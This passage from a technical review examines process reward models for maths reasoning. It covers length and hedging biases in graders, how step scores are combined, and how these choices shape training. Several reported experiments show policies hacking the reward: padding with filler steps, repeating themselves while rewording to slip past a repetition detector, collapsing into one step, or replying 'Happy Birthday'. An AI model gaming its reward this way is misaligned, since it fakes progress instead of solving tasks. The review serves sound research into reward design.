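The full method also helped with stronger policies. With solutions by Qwen3-Next-80B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 85.2% to 90.4% and mean length fell from 1,051 to 755. Shortening the chosen solutions therefore seems fairly unlikely to hurt accuracy, and sometimes improves it. However, these results are weaker evidence of a length bias than the direct comparison of scores.

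### A near-zero effect in two named PRMs

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on two named PRMs, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels. They had GPT-4o rewrite solutions from ProcessBench and then check that the operations, results and logic were the same. They also inspected by hand any pair whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in a solution's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets.

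| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

Adding words lowered the scores slightly, but so did removing them. The Qwen PRM scored the two edits the same, and the Skywork PRM scored the wordier one 0.01 higher. Any rewriting seems to lower scores a little, whatever it does to the length.

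For the Qwen PRM, this small drop in score may arise because Tiwari and colleagues use the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution. If rewording a step moves its score up or down at random, the solution's score falls whenever a reworded step drops below the previous minimum, but it rises only if the weakest step improves. On average it will fall, even if the PRM doesn't favour any style. Edits that add words and edits that remove them share this disadvantage, so comparing them is more informative than either figure alone.

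The same rule could also hide a real preference. Tiwari and colleagues illustrate each edit with a single step. If an edit changed only one step in a ten-step solution, a higher score for that step would matter only when it was the lowest-scoring of the ten. Raising the edited step's score by 0.1 might then raise the solution's score by only about 0.01 on average. For the Skywork PRM, they use the score of the last step, which an edit to an earlier step affects only indirectly. Their result is therefore good evidence that modest changes in wording barely affect these solution scores, but it doesn't show how the edited step's score changed.

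Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these PRMs have largely overcome the length and style biases of whole-response reward models. That is a reasonable reading of the averages for ordinary rewrites, but in their training runs a policy learned to raise another Skywork PRM's scores partly through style.

### Long steps and a prompted rater

In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) studied a prompted language model instead of a trained PRM. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model (listed as GPT-5.4-mini in their settings), mark 594,690 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound, and compared its verdicts with the human labels. They treated only steps that humans had labeled positive as sound, so neutral steps counted as unsound.

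| Length of step (characters) | Steps | Sound according to people | Sound according to GPT-5-mini | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 93,250 | 90.4% | 80.3% | −10.1 |
| 50–100 | 253,448 | 91.7% | 85.0% | −6.7 |
| 100–200 | 229,984 | 91.3% | 83.7% | −7.6 |
| 200–500 | 17,820 | 92.1% | 62.2% | −29.9 |

Another 188 steps were longer than 500 characters, and the difference for them was also about 30 points. People accepted steps of up to 500 characters at nearly the same rate whatever their length, so the drop is in GPT-5-mini's ratings. This is the opposite of the verbosity bias that earlier researchers found in language models judging whole responses.

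But nobody experimentally varied the length of these steps, so the long ones, about 3% of the total, may also differ from the others in position, function and amount of content. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini graded more strictly as a solution went on. Its gap to the human labels went from +2.7 points in the first fifth of a solution to −32.2 in the last. They say that long steps tend to come later, and that the length effect is strongest for computation steps, which tend to be the longest.

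The step types also differ a lot. Setup steps define variables, strategy steps choose an approach, inference steps draw conclusions from earlier ones, verification steps check a result, and restatements add nothing new. The figures below are GPT-5-mini's ratings minus the human labels, in points, so a negative number means GPT-5-mini was too strict.

| Type of step | First fifth of the solution | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
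|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | +2.6 | −2.2 | −12.0 |
| Strategy | +3.5 | −1.0 | −14.7 |
| Inference | −7.3 | −12.9 | −27.9 |
| Computation | −2.5 | −13.8 | −34.4 |
| Verification | +13.7 | −15.1 | −30.2 |
| Restatement | +9.7 | −3.3 | −43.9 |

GPT-5-mini was lenient on checks near the start of a solution and harsh on those near the end. It was harshest on late restatements, perhaps because they repeat earlier work. The results for checks and restatements are the least certain, however, because GPT-5-mini also assigned the step types. Another model, GLM-5.2, classified 200 of the steps and agreed with over 90% of the computation and strategy labels, but only 27% of the labels for restatements and 12% of those for checks.

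Position and type could explain much of the length effect. Suppose the long steps are all computations and GPT-5-mini treats them like other computations at the same point in a solution. The gap for computations is −21.0 points in the fourth fifth and −34.4 in the last. For the long steps to average −29.9, about two thirds of them would have to be in the last fifth and the rest in the fourth. If they were typical of all types of step, about 85% would have to be in the last fifth. Only 8% of all steps are in the last fifth, so the long steps would have to be heavily concentrated there. That is possible, since the last fifth has more than enough steps to include them all, but checking it would require length figures for each part of the solution.

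Another possible explanation is that longer steps contain more claims. The gap hardly changes up to 200 characters, then jumps by more than 20 points and stays there. A penalty for length itself would more likely produce a gradual decline. The jump would make sense if steps of over 200 characters usually contain several claims. Suppose that GPT-5-mini accepts a single claim 84% of the time and judges each claim independently. It would then accept a step with three claims $0.84^3$, or 59%, of the time, close to the 62% observed. If this explanation is right, the three-round version of the tournament step would score badly, but a wordy paraphrase of the one-round version would score as well as the original.

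GPT-5-mini was also a poor judge of these steps overall. On a test set of 1,000, it caught only 21% of those labelled unsound and rejected 16% of those labelled sound. The labels count neutral steps as unsound, which may partly explain the low detection rate, since a rater looking for errors has no reason to reject a step that makes no progress. Either way, the results may not carry over to more capable graders.

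Some of the strictness was easy to remove. LUCID, the method the paper is named after, gives the rater a short message describing its bias and has it grade again. In one case, the message described GPT-5-mini as too strict overall, especially on computation, verification and late steps. The overall gap on the test set then shrank from 7.8 to 0.9 points, the gap for computation from 14.6 to 3.6 and for verification from 11.9 to 3.0. A message that mentioned only the overall gap improved accuracy about as much. But on a test with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, so the feedback made GPT-5-mini more lenient without making it much better at telling good steps from bad.

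### Why the results differ

*LUCID* is the easiest to reconcile with the other two. It compares different steps instead of two versions of the same step, and its grader, GPT-5-mini, is a prompted model instead of a trained PRM. GPT-5-mini could rate long steps lower because of their content and still rate a wordy paraphrase as high as the original or higher.

The conflict between *CoLD* and *Reward Under Attack* is harder to resolve, because both lengthened steps while preserving their meaning. The published examples don't suggest that the results differ because Tiwari and colleagues made smaller edits. Their wordier step is about two and a half times as long as the original, while the rewrite that Zheng and colleagues show for the first step of a geometry problem nearly doubles its number of words. This is thin evidence, since it rests on one example from each study.

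Repetition could matter more. Only Zheng and colleagues tested it, and a PRM may score a repeated sentence differently from a fuller explanation. Repetition might explain some of the long solutions in their selection test, where the lengthened versions included repeated steps, but it can't explain the whole conflict because the scores in their plot rose for paraphrases. The conflict more likely arises because Zheng and colleagues lengthened every step and compared step scores, while Tiwari and colleagues compared solution scores, perhaps after changing only one step.

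Both studies include a Qwen2.5-Math PRM, but this doesn't rule out the choice of PRM as an explanation. Zheng and colleagues report results for it only in the selection test, where a tiny penalty can change which solution is selected. Wording could have almost no effect on the Qwen PRM's scores, as Tiwari and colleagues found, and a correction that favours brevity could still lead to much shorter solutions being selected. If the changes in score follow a normal distribution with their average of −0.01 and standard deviation of 0.02, the wordier version would score higher than the original only about three times in ten.

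One result is evidence against this. Before any correction, the Qwen PRM chose MATH500 solutions with a mean length of 649, twice EurusPRM's 324, from the same MetaMath candidates. Its choices were also less often correct (36.4% against 43.2%). The Qwen PRM may favour longer solutions, or a few extremely long ones may have raised the average. But on GSM-Plus its choices averaged 292, the same as Math-Shepherd's and shorter than EurusPRM's 324. A strong general preference for wordy steps should have appeared there too, so the near-zero result is the better guide to this PRM. The unnamed PRM in the direct test may well have a real length bias.

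## How combining and optimising step scores changes the style

A system can produce long solutions even when its PRM favours no style. Suppose a perfect PRM gives every line of the three tournament solutions a score of 1. Adding up the scores gives the wordy solution 15 points, the standard solution 7 and the brief solution 1. Averaging them gives all three solutions the same score.

### Five ways to combine step scores

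For a solution of $n$ steps with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ between 0 and 1, the usual rules are:

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \qquad \text{product} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

$$\text{minimum} = \min(r_1, \dots, r_n) \qquad \text{last step} = r_n$$

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues used the product for this reason. Taking the minimum rates a solution by its lowest-scoring step. The last-step rule uses only the final score, on the assumption that it reflects the earlier steps because the PRM's input includes them.

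In a hypothetical example, a PRM scores the four steps of solution A at 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The third step scores lower because it is a *leap*, a sound move whose intermediate justification the writer has left out. Solution B spells out the same argument in ten steps, each scoring 0.95. A padded version of B adds ten filler steps, such as restatements of earlier lines, which also score 0.95.

| Rule | A | B | B with ten filler steps |
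|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.3 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

(The last-step rule is missing because its result depends on how much an earlier leap lowers the PRM's score for the final line, which these numbers don't show.)

A rule can penalise a leap without rewarding length. All four rules rank B above A, but only the sum rewards the filler. The filler doesn't change the mean or the minimum, and it lowers the product enough to put the padded version below A. Under the product, B loses its lead once it reaches 17 steps.

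The same pattern appears if one asks what happens when a writer adds one more step with score $s$:

| Rule | Effect of the extra step | When it raises the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Adds $s$ | Whenever $s$ is above zero |
| Mean | Adds $(s - \text{mean})/(n+1)$ | When $s$ is above the current mean |
| Product | Multiplies by $s$ | Never |
| Minimum | No change, or a fall to $s$ | Never |
| Last step | Replaces the old score with $s$ | When $s$ is above the previous last score |

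Scoring a solution by its lowest step score probably favours short solutions a little, because real scores are noisy. Suppose a PRM wrongly scores 5% of sound steps below 0.6. If these errors are independent, 19% of sound four-step solutions will contain at least one such score, compared with 40% of ten-step solutions and 64% of twenty-step solutions.

The product and the minimum also penalise a single unusual step the most. Suppose nine steps of a ten-step solution score 0.95 and the other scores 0.4 because its method is unfamiliar. Compared with a solution whose ten steps all score 0.95, the sum and the mean are 6% lower, while the product and the minimum are 58% lower. A developer who switches from the sum to the minimum to stop padding therefore makes any bias against unfamiliar methods lower the score more.

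A flaw in the rule matters most in reinforcement learning, where its effect can build up as the policy changes.

### Training on summed scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, with a reward for a correct final answer plus the sum of step scores from a PRM trained on rollout labels. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy on the MATH collection of competition problems from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the summed step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and the responses grew much longer, with many more steps.

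One of these responses answers a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. Its first steps, "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, although none contains any mathematics. Much later, the steps shrink to a single word or an emoji and score between 0.12 and 0.20. The scores across the whole response add up to 146.42.

The PRM and the summing rule both contributed to this. The PRM failed by giving "Understand pattern" a score of 0.98. It did give the meaningless later steps low scores, but they still increased the total reward because any score above zero adds to the sum. In the experimental settings that Gao and colleagues list, a correct answer is worth 5 points. Six filler steps at 0.95 add up to more than that, and so do 42 steps at 0.12.

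The obvious remedies are to divide the total by the number of steps or to subtract a fixed penalty for each step. Gao and colleagues tested both on an ordinary solution padded with nonsense steps, repeats of a middle step or repeats of the last sentence. With enough repeats of the last sentence, the padded solution still scored above the original under both remedies. A fixed penalty fails whenever a filler step scores more than the penalty. Dividing by the number of steps gives the mean, which rises if the repeated sentence scores above average. In the example, repeating the last step four times raises A's mean from 0.825 to 0.8625.

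Their own first fix, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Steps can no longer earn points, and they lose points only if they score below the threshold. With $\eta = 0.9$, solution A gets −0.3 because of its leap, and both versions of B get 0. But if the threshold is 0.97, every step in B loses 0.02, so B gets −0.2 and the padded version gets −0.4.

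Their second fix, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each score. For a solution with $K$ steps:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets nothing from the PRM because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. Adding up these values from any earlier step onwards cancels all the later scores and leaves only that step's own score. In solution A, the four values are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0, so the credit is 0.6 from the leap onwards and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 from the step before it. Later filler adds nothing to an earlier step's credit, but the leap still gets less than the step before it.

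| Reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.2% (after one pass) |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Both fixes prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Gao and colleagues trained six models with both fixes. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, this changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the models always chose the most likely next token. The gains were often larger, up to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their responses at random.

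Summed scores can also train a policy to do too little. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the PRM could give negative scores, so a wrong step lost points. Under the sum, each step gets credit for its own score and all later scores. In one response from their training run, three steps of preliminary thinking came before six steps of flawed solution. The thinking steps got advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps got negative ones, including the first, which was correct but had errors after it. Training on this response makes the model more likely to write the thinking and less likely to write the solution.

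Training on summed scores collapsed after about 25 iterations (rounds of sampling solutions and adjusting the model), even in a run where a tenth of the problems had checked answers. By iteration 80 the models averaged about 30% on five sets of maths problems, down from 39.5% before training. In a typical response to a trigonometry problem, the model writes seven neatly titled steps, in which it proposes standard identities and finally recommends adding the results to obtain the final value, but it never gives that value.

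This example is closer than the emoji to the worry that careful-looking reasoning can score higher than sound reasoning. The response is orderly and conventional, and each step proposes something reasonable. A step that only makes a proposal is hard to mark wrong, whereas a calculation can lose points. The policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment had no such reason to stop, because even its worst steps earned some reward.

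### Repetition, and a product written as a sum

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, found that the policy repeated itself. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on scores from a standard PRM and, in a separate run, on scores from PQM, a PRM that learns to rank steps instead of classifying them. Neither run used checked answers. In both, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became very long. A repeat score, which measures recurring word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, came close to 1.

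Their alternative, Conditional Reward Modeling, is a form of the product rule. The reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that the solution goes wrong at step $t$, given that it has not gone wrong before. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

These rewards add up to the logarithm of a product:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

The product on the right is the estimated probability that the solution reaches the correct answer. Because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, an extra step can only lower the total. If we treat the scores in the example as values of $1 - h_t$, a filler step at 0.95 lowers the total by 0.05 and the leap at 0.6 lowers it by 0.51, about as much as ten filler steps.

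Training on this reward stayed stable and did not cause the same repetition. The resulting model solved 77.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on the standard PRM and 76.2% for one trained only on checked answers. The researchers attribute the stability to more precise credit for each step. The sign of the rewards may explain the lack of padding more simply, since Clip also works by never letting a step earn points.

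However, phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" became more frequent per 1,000 tokens as accuracy rose. They hardly increased in the runs with the standard PRM and PQM. Talk of checking can therefore increase under a rule that doesn't reward padding, but the rule may not be the cause, because R1-Zero showed a similar change with no step scores.

### Averages and step counts

A mean of step scores doesn't pay for every extra step, but a policy can raise it by surrounding a doubtful step with easy ones. This is what happened in one of the experiments by Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*. Their PRM writes an explanation before it marks each step as correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict $y$ on the whole solution, which is 1 or 0. If it marks $k$ of $n$ steps as correct, the reward for a correctly formatted solution is

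$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y$$

The reward and the number of steps both rose steadily during training. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps at iteration 80 and 39 steps at iteration 270. By then it was splitting simple additions into several intermediate calculations. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four designs Rahman and colleagues compared.

Even a small incentive can have such an effect, because Rahman and colleagues used group relative policy optimization, the method behind R1-Zero, which magnifies small differences when the rewards in a group are close together. If one step is wrong, 18 of 19 steps are correct in the short version and 38 of 39 in the long one. With a weight of 0.4, the difference in reward is only about 0.011. But suppose the PRM rejects all 16 solutions to a hard problem, each because of one wrong step, and half have 19 steps and half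 have 39. The long solutions then get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, the same as if half the group had been right and half wrong.

Another of their designs, Selective Advantage, uses the step marks only to decide which steps the overall verdict applies to. It keeps a positive advantage for steps marked correct and a negative one for steps marked incorrect, and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this led to even more splitting. As solutions grew, the PRM detected fewer of the errors in them, so it no longer filtered out many steps. Selective Advantage had the highest accuracy of the four designs, averaging 44.0% over three tests, though that figure may come from a run with the penalty.

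A third design, Global Step-Reward, divides by the number of steps in a different place and had the opposite effect. Each step of a solution with $K$ steps gets $+1/K$ if it is correct and $-1/K$ if not. The training program then standardises these values over all the steps of all the solutions in the group. Without a step penalty, policies learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

A small example shows why. Suppose a group contains 15 correct solutions of ten steps each and one correct solution of a single step. Each step in the long solutions gets 0.1 and the single step gets 1. The average over all 151 steps is about 0.106, so every step in the long solutions is slightly below average. After standardisation, the single step gets about +12, while the values in each long solution add up to about −0.8. All 16 solutions are correct, and this part of the reward still favours one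 of them heavily. (It makes up a fifth of the total advantage.)

Cheng and colleagues produced the same collapse with another formula. To judge whether a step had done better than expected, they subtracted a baseline, which was the average step reward of the other responses to the same problem. They subtracted it once per step, so when two responses had equal total rewards, the one with more steps lost more. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that separated its steps, and eventually wrote everything as one step with too many tokens. They solved this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum permitted length instead of the number of steps.

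Neither collapse into one step required shorter reasoning, because a one-step solution can contain as many words as a forty-step one. Step counts and word counts can move in opposite directions, and a policy can exploit this whenever it controls where its steps begin and end.

### Training on the minimum

When Cheng and colleagues combine step scores by taking the minimum, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. In their nine-step example, this makes all the advantages negative. The first wrong step is reduced the most, and the thinking steps also lose credit because they led to it.

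Trained this way with process rewards alone, a model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on the five sets of problems, slightly more than the 48.3% of a model trained only with rewards for correct answers. Training was stable for more than 200 iterations, but at about iteration 270 the process rewards rose while the rewards for correct answers, which the researchers recorded but didn't use in this run, fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

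All of their runs that relied on the PRM alone had this problem. Cheng and colleagues explain that their PRM scores a step from the question and the text so far, with no information about whether more text will follow. A harmless opening can therefore get a high score even if the response ends there. When the lowest step score determines the response's score, later steps can't raise it, so a policy that produces one safe sentence has no incentive to continue. Checked answers for a tenth of the problems provided that incentive, and training remained stable while the average rose to 53.3%.

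Checked answers didn't always prevent padding. In another run that used them, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards. From iteration 361, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers, and the training collapsed within five iterations. Cheng and colleagues withheld the reward for a correct answer when a program detected repetition, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program didn't detect.

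Cheng and colleagues blame the collapse on the rewards for these correct but repetitive answers. Their version of the minimum might also have contributed. Instead of the exact minimum, they use a weighted sum in which low scores count for much more than high ones:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}} \cdot r_i$$

With their setting of $T = 0.1$, solution A gets 0.64, close to its true minimum of 0.6. Adding ten filler steps at 0.95 raises the total to 0.70. The leap still has most of the weight, but some of it shifts to the filler. The exact minimum would neither reward nor penalise this filler.

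### Shorter and safer solutions

A policy can exploit step scores by writing less as well as by padding. *URSA* (2025), a study of maths problems that include images, reports that its model's analysis became more conservative and its responses more concise during training with process rewards. This is a milder case than "Happy Birthday", because the policy still attempted the problems.

The aggregation rules may explain this. Leaving out a step that might score badly raises the expected minimum, and it also raises the mean if the step would have been below average. A policy can therefore score higher by attempting less than by explaining more. This is harmful if the policy leaves out a necessary deduction, but it improves the solution if the policy leaves out only restatements. In either case, the reward favours caution without wordiness, so the *URSA* result is evidence against treating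 caution and wordiness as one style.

Tiwari and colleagues found in *Reward Under Attack* that wording had almost no effect on two PRMs. They also used PRMs as rewards in training. With the Qwen PRM, the policy's responses collapsed to a single opening sentence with no content. Cheng and colleagues' runs ended similarly, possibly for the same reason, since an introductory sentence makes no claim that the PRM could mark as wrong. This is strong evidence against the idea that training on step scores always produces wordy reasoning, but it doesn't show that the PRM gives concise solutions higher scores, because the responses no longer contained any solution.

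The other run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, and its average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641. Tiwari and colleagues then rephrased the responses to see how much of the gain depended on the wording, and about 43% of it (roughly 0.17) disappeared. The rest didn't depend on the exact wording. It could reflect better reasoning, or a structure or type of content that the PRM overrates.

A drop of 0.17 is far larger than the 0.02 by which rephrasing lowered the Skywork scores of ordinary solutions. Both figures can be right because rephrasing ordinary solutions measured the average effect of changing the wording, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever wording the PRM scores highest. A PRM can score two normal ways of writing a step almost equally and still score a step far too highly for using a phrase that few people would use. Even a carefully measured near-zero effect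 on existing solutions is therefore only weak reassurance about what a policy will write after training.

The comparison is not exact, because the test on ordinary solutions used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which may be harder to exploit than the smaller one. The policy also had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it only on AIME problems, which a policy that small can rarely solve. It therefore had few chances to get a high score with correct solutions. A stronger policy or easier problems might have led to a smaller change in style.

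## Whether graders reward or punish doubt and checking

Hedges and checking steps can both make reasoning look careful, but a grader may treat them in opposite ways. Compare two lines from an attempt at the tournament problem:

- "Round one probably has 17 matches."
- "Let me check whether round one has 17 matches."

The right number is 18, so the first line is wrong even with "probably" in it. The second line mentions the same wrong number without asserting it, so a grader that looks only for errors would find none. If both lines said 18, a grader that penalises uncertainty might score the first below a plain "Round one has 18 matches", while the second would still make no claim that could be wrong.

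This advantage shrinks once the writer carries out the check. For example, either calculation in "18 matches use 36 players, and 36 + 1 = 37" could have been wrong. Graders also aren't always lenient with checks. In *LUCID*, GPT-5-mini was more generous than people to verification steps near the start of a solution and much harsher near the end. Still, graders can reward writing that asserts nothing, as they did with Cheng and colleagues' policies that wrote only preliminary thinking or a single harmless sentence.

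### Hedged claims

Most research on uncertainty wording uses graders that score whole answers, so applying the results to single steps is an inference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as judges. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to existing answers, and people checked the edited versions. In one test, the judges had to mark an answer to a factual question as correct or incorrect, using a reference answer. In the other, they had to choose which of two responses to an instruction was correct.

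| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain → hedged | Correct response picked: neither hedged → only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

(The middle column covers answers that GPT-4 wrote. On correct answers from another system, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by only 6.6 points.)

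Hedging lowered the scores of correct answers in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was GPT-4-turbo grading single answers, though it did mark hedged answers down when grading pairs. The larger Llama model was much less sensitive to hedging than the smaller one, so the bias might be weaker in current models, which are far more capable than those tested. GPT-4o's 19-point drop makes this uncertain.

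The judges could compare each factual answer with the reference, so ignorance of the right answer can't explain the drop. Some of the hedges may have looked like refusals, since one was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". People, however, were barely less accurate on hedged answers. Nine annotators graded 100 of the factual answers, with three annotators for each version, and were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

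Other data suggest that people do prefer unhedged text. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of texts used to train a reward model, with one text in each pair marked as better. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The difference is small, and since the texts in a pair also differed in content, the hedged ones may simply have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to answer exam questions and express their certainty, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the confidently worded ones.

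The two results are therefore compatible. People who judge correctness against a reference answer can ignore a hedge, while people who choose between two texts may reject the hedged one for its wording or for its mistakes. The labelers for PRM800K judged whether each step was correct and reasonable, which is closer to the first task. Their labels may therefore contain less bias against hedges than ordinary preference data, although labelers could still have judged a step less reasonable because it was hedged.

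The reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant trained on these collections had a much stronger preference. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for confident wording such as "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 for hedged wording. Confident wording lowered the score by more than half as much as hedged wording did, so the model seems to penalise comments about certainty in general, not just expressions of doubt.

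In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer reward models from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI. They compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." on four sets of multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was hedged, the models ranked it above a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and larger for the newer ones, between 22.6 and 30.6 points.

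The results on school maths were more extreme. All five models did worse than chance when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plainly worded, preferring the correct answer only 25% to 47% of the time. The four newer models also preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged version in over 99% of cases, whether or not they had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one when neither was hedged.

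A PRM would probably react less strongly to hedging than these reward models did. The maths answers in this test had no working, so the reward models had little to judge except the number and the wording. In a written solution, the grader can check the calculation, and the hedge is a smaller part of the text. PRMs also learn from correctness labels instead of general preferences. However, a prompted language model that grades steps may well behave like the judges in the first table, because it is the same kind of grader. Even a small penalty could matter under the minimum or product rule, where one hedged step can lower the score of the whole solution.

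### A filter against doubt

Developers sometimes penalise doubt deliberately. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (URSA, 2025) includes an evaluation prompt that requires solutions to be "free of any elements of doubt or speculative reasoning". The prompt lists phrases to avoid, including "more conditions are needed", "the answer seems questionable" and "let us assume".

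The researchers used this prompt to filter whole solutions, not to score steps, before they trained their language model on MMathCoT-1M, a collection of about a million worked examples. Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model, had written or rewritten these solutions after being given the correct answers and told to trust them. Sometimes it couldn't find a natural route to the answer and wrote "we must trust the answer" or "let me assume". The researchers took such phrases as a sign that Gemini had forced the solution to fit the answer.

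The filter makes sense for that purpose, because doubt about an answer the writer knows is correct usually means the reasoning has failed. But it could also remove sound work. "Let us assume" is a normal way to begin a proof by contradiction, and a solution should point out when a problem really lacks a condition. It is unclear how strictly the filter worked, because the prompt's final instructions are to answer yes or no according to whether the solution's conclusion matches the standard answer, with no mention of doubt.

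The filter could still have affected the PRM indirectly. The researchers trained their language model, URSA-8B, on the filtered solutions, then built the PRM from URSA-8B and trained it largely on solutions that URSA-8B wrote. If the filter made URSA-8B express doubt less often, the PRM had fewer chances to learn when a hedged step is sound.

It did not eliminate doubt, though. In one solution that the researchers reproduce from reinforcement learning, the policy writes "Hmm" and "Maybe", then guesses that the perimeter of a triangle equals the length of a certain line. The guess is right, but the solution never justifies it. The researchers use this as an example of a shortcut that training should discourage. A low score here would be fair, since the hedges accurately mark a missing justification that the argument would still need if "Maybe" were deleted.

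### Self-correction

A writer who finds a mistake has to admit that an earlier step was wrong. In a line-by-line solution, the mistake stays on the page and keeps its own score. Suppose the standard tournament solution contains a slip in line 2 and corrects it in an extra line:

1. Round one has 18 matches and leaves 19 players.
2. Round two has 9 matches and leaves 9.
3. Wait, one player sits out, so it leaves 10.

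The remaining lines are right. Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to every correct line and 0.10 to every wrong one, and that if the writer never notices the slip, all the later lines are wrong too.

| Rule | No slip | Slip, then correction | Slip without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.000001 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

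The minimum gives no credit for the correction. The product ranks the corrected solution above the uncorrected one, but still cuts the corrected solution's score by 90% for a slip that does no harm in the end. The last-step rule scores the corrected solution as if it had never contained the slip.

These numbers hold only if the PRM recognises the recovery, which depends on its training labels. Rollout labels can reward a correction, because a completer is more likely to reach 36 if it continues from line 3 than from line 2. But for about 300,000 of the 1.1 million examples used to train the URSA PRM, the researchers had Gemini insert a misreading of the diagram or chart into a correct solution, continue from there, and label every step after the misreading as wrong. Those labels fit the examples, because the solutions never recover, but a PRM could learn from them never to give a high score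 to a step after an error.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* contains one example of the finished PRM grading a self-correction. In a geometry solution, the writer concludes that an angle is 115°, adds "However, this is incorrect. Let's reconsider", and ends with 65° as the answer. The PRM gave this step 0.47. The writer was right to withdraw the 115°, but the correct answer was 50°, so the low score may be due to the wrong answer rather than the self-correction. Three earlier steps in the same solution had no such wording and scored between 0.46 and 0.67.

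The training method in the same paper can also make a visible slip costly. A solution with the right answer normally earns a reward of 1. The program looks for the largest proportional fall in PRM score from one step to the next, $\delta$, and deducts a penalty $\gamma$ if that fall reaches a threshold $\rho$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right and } \delta < \rho \\ 1-\gamma & \text{if the answer is right and } \delta \geq \rho \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

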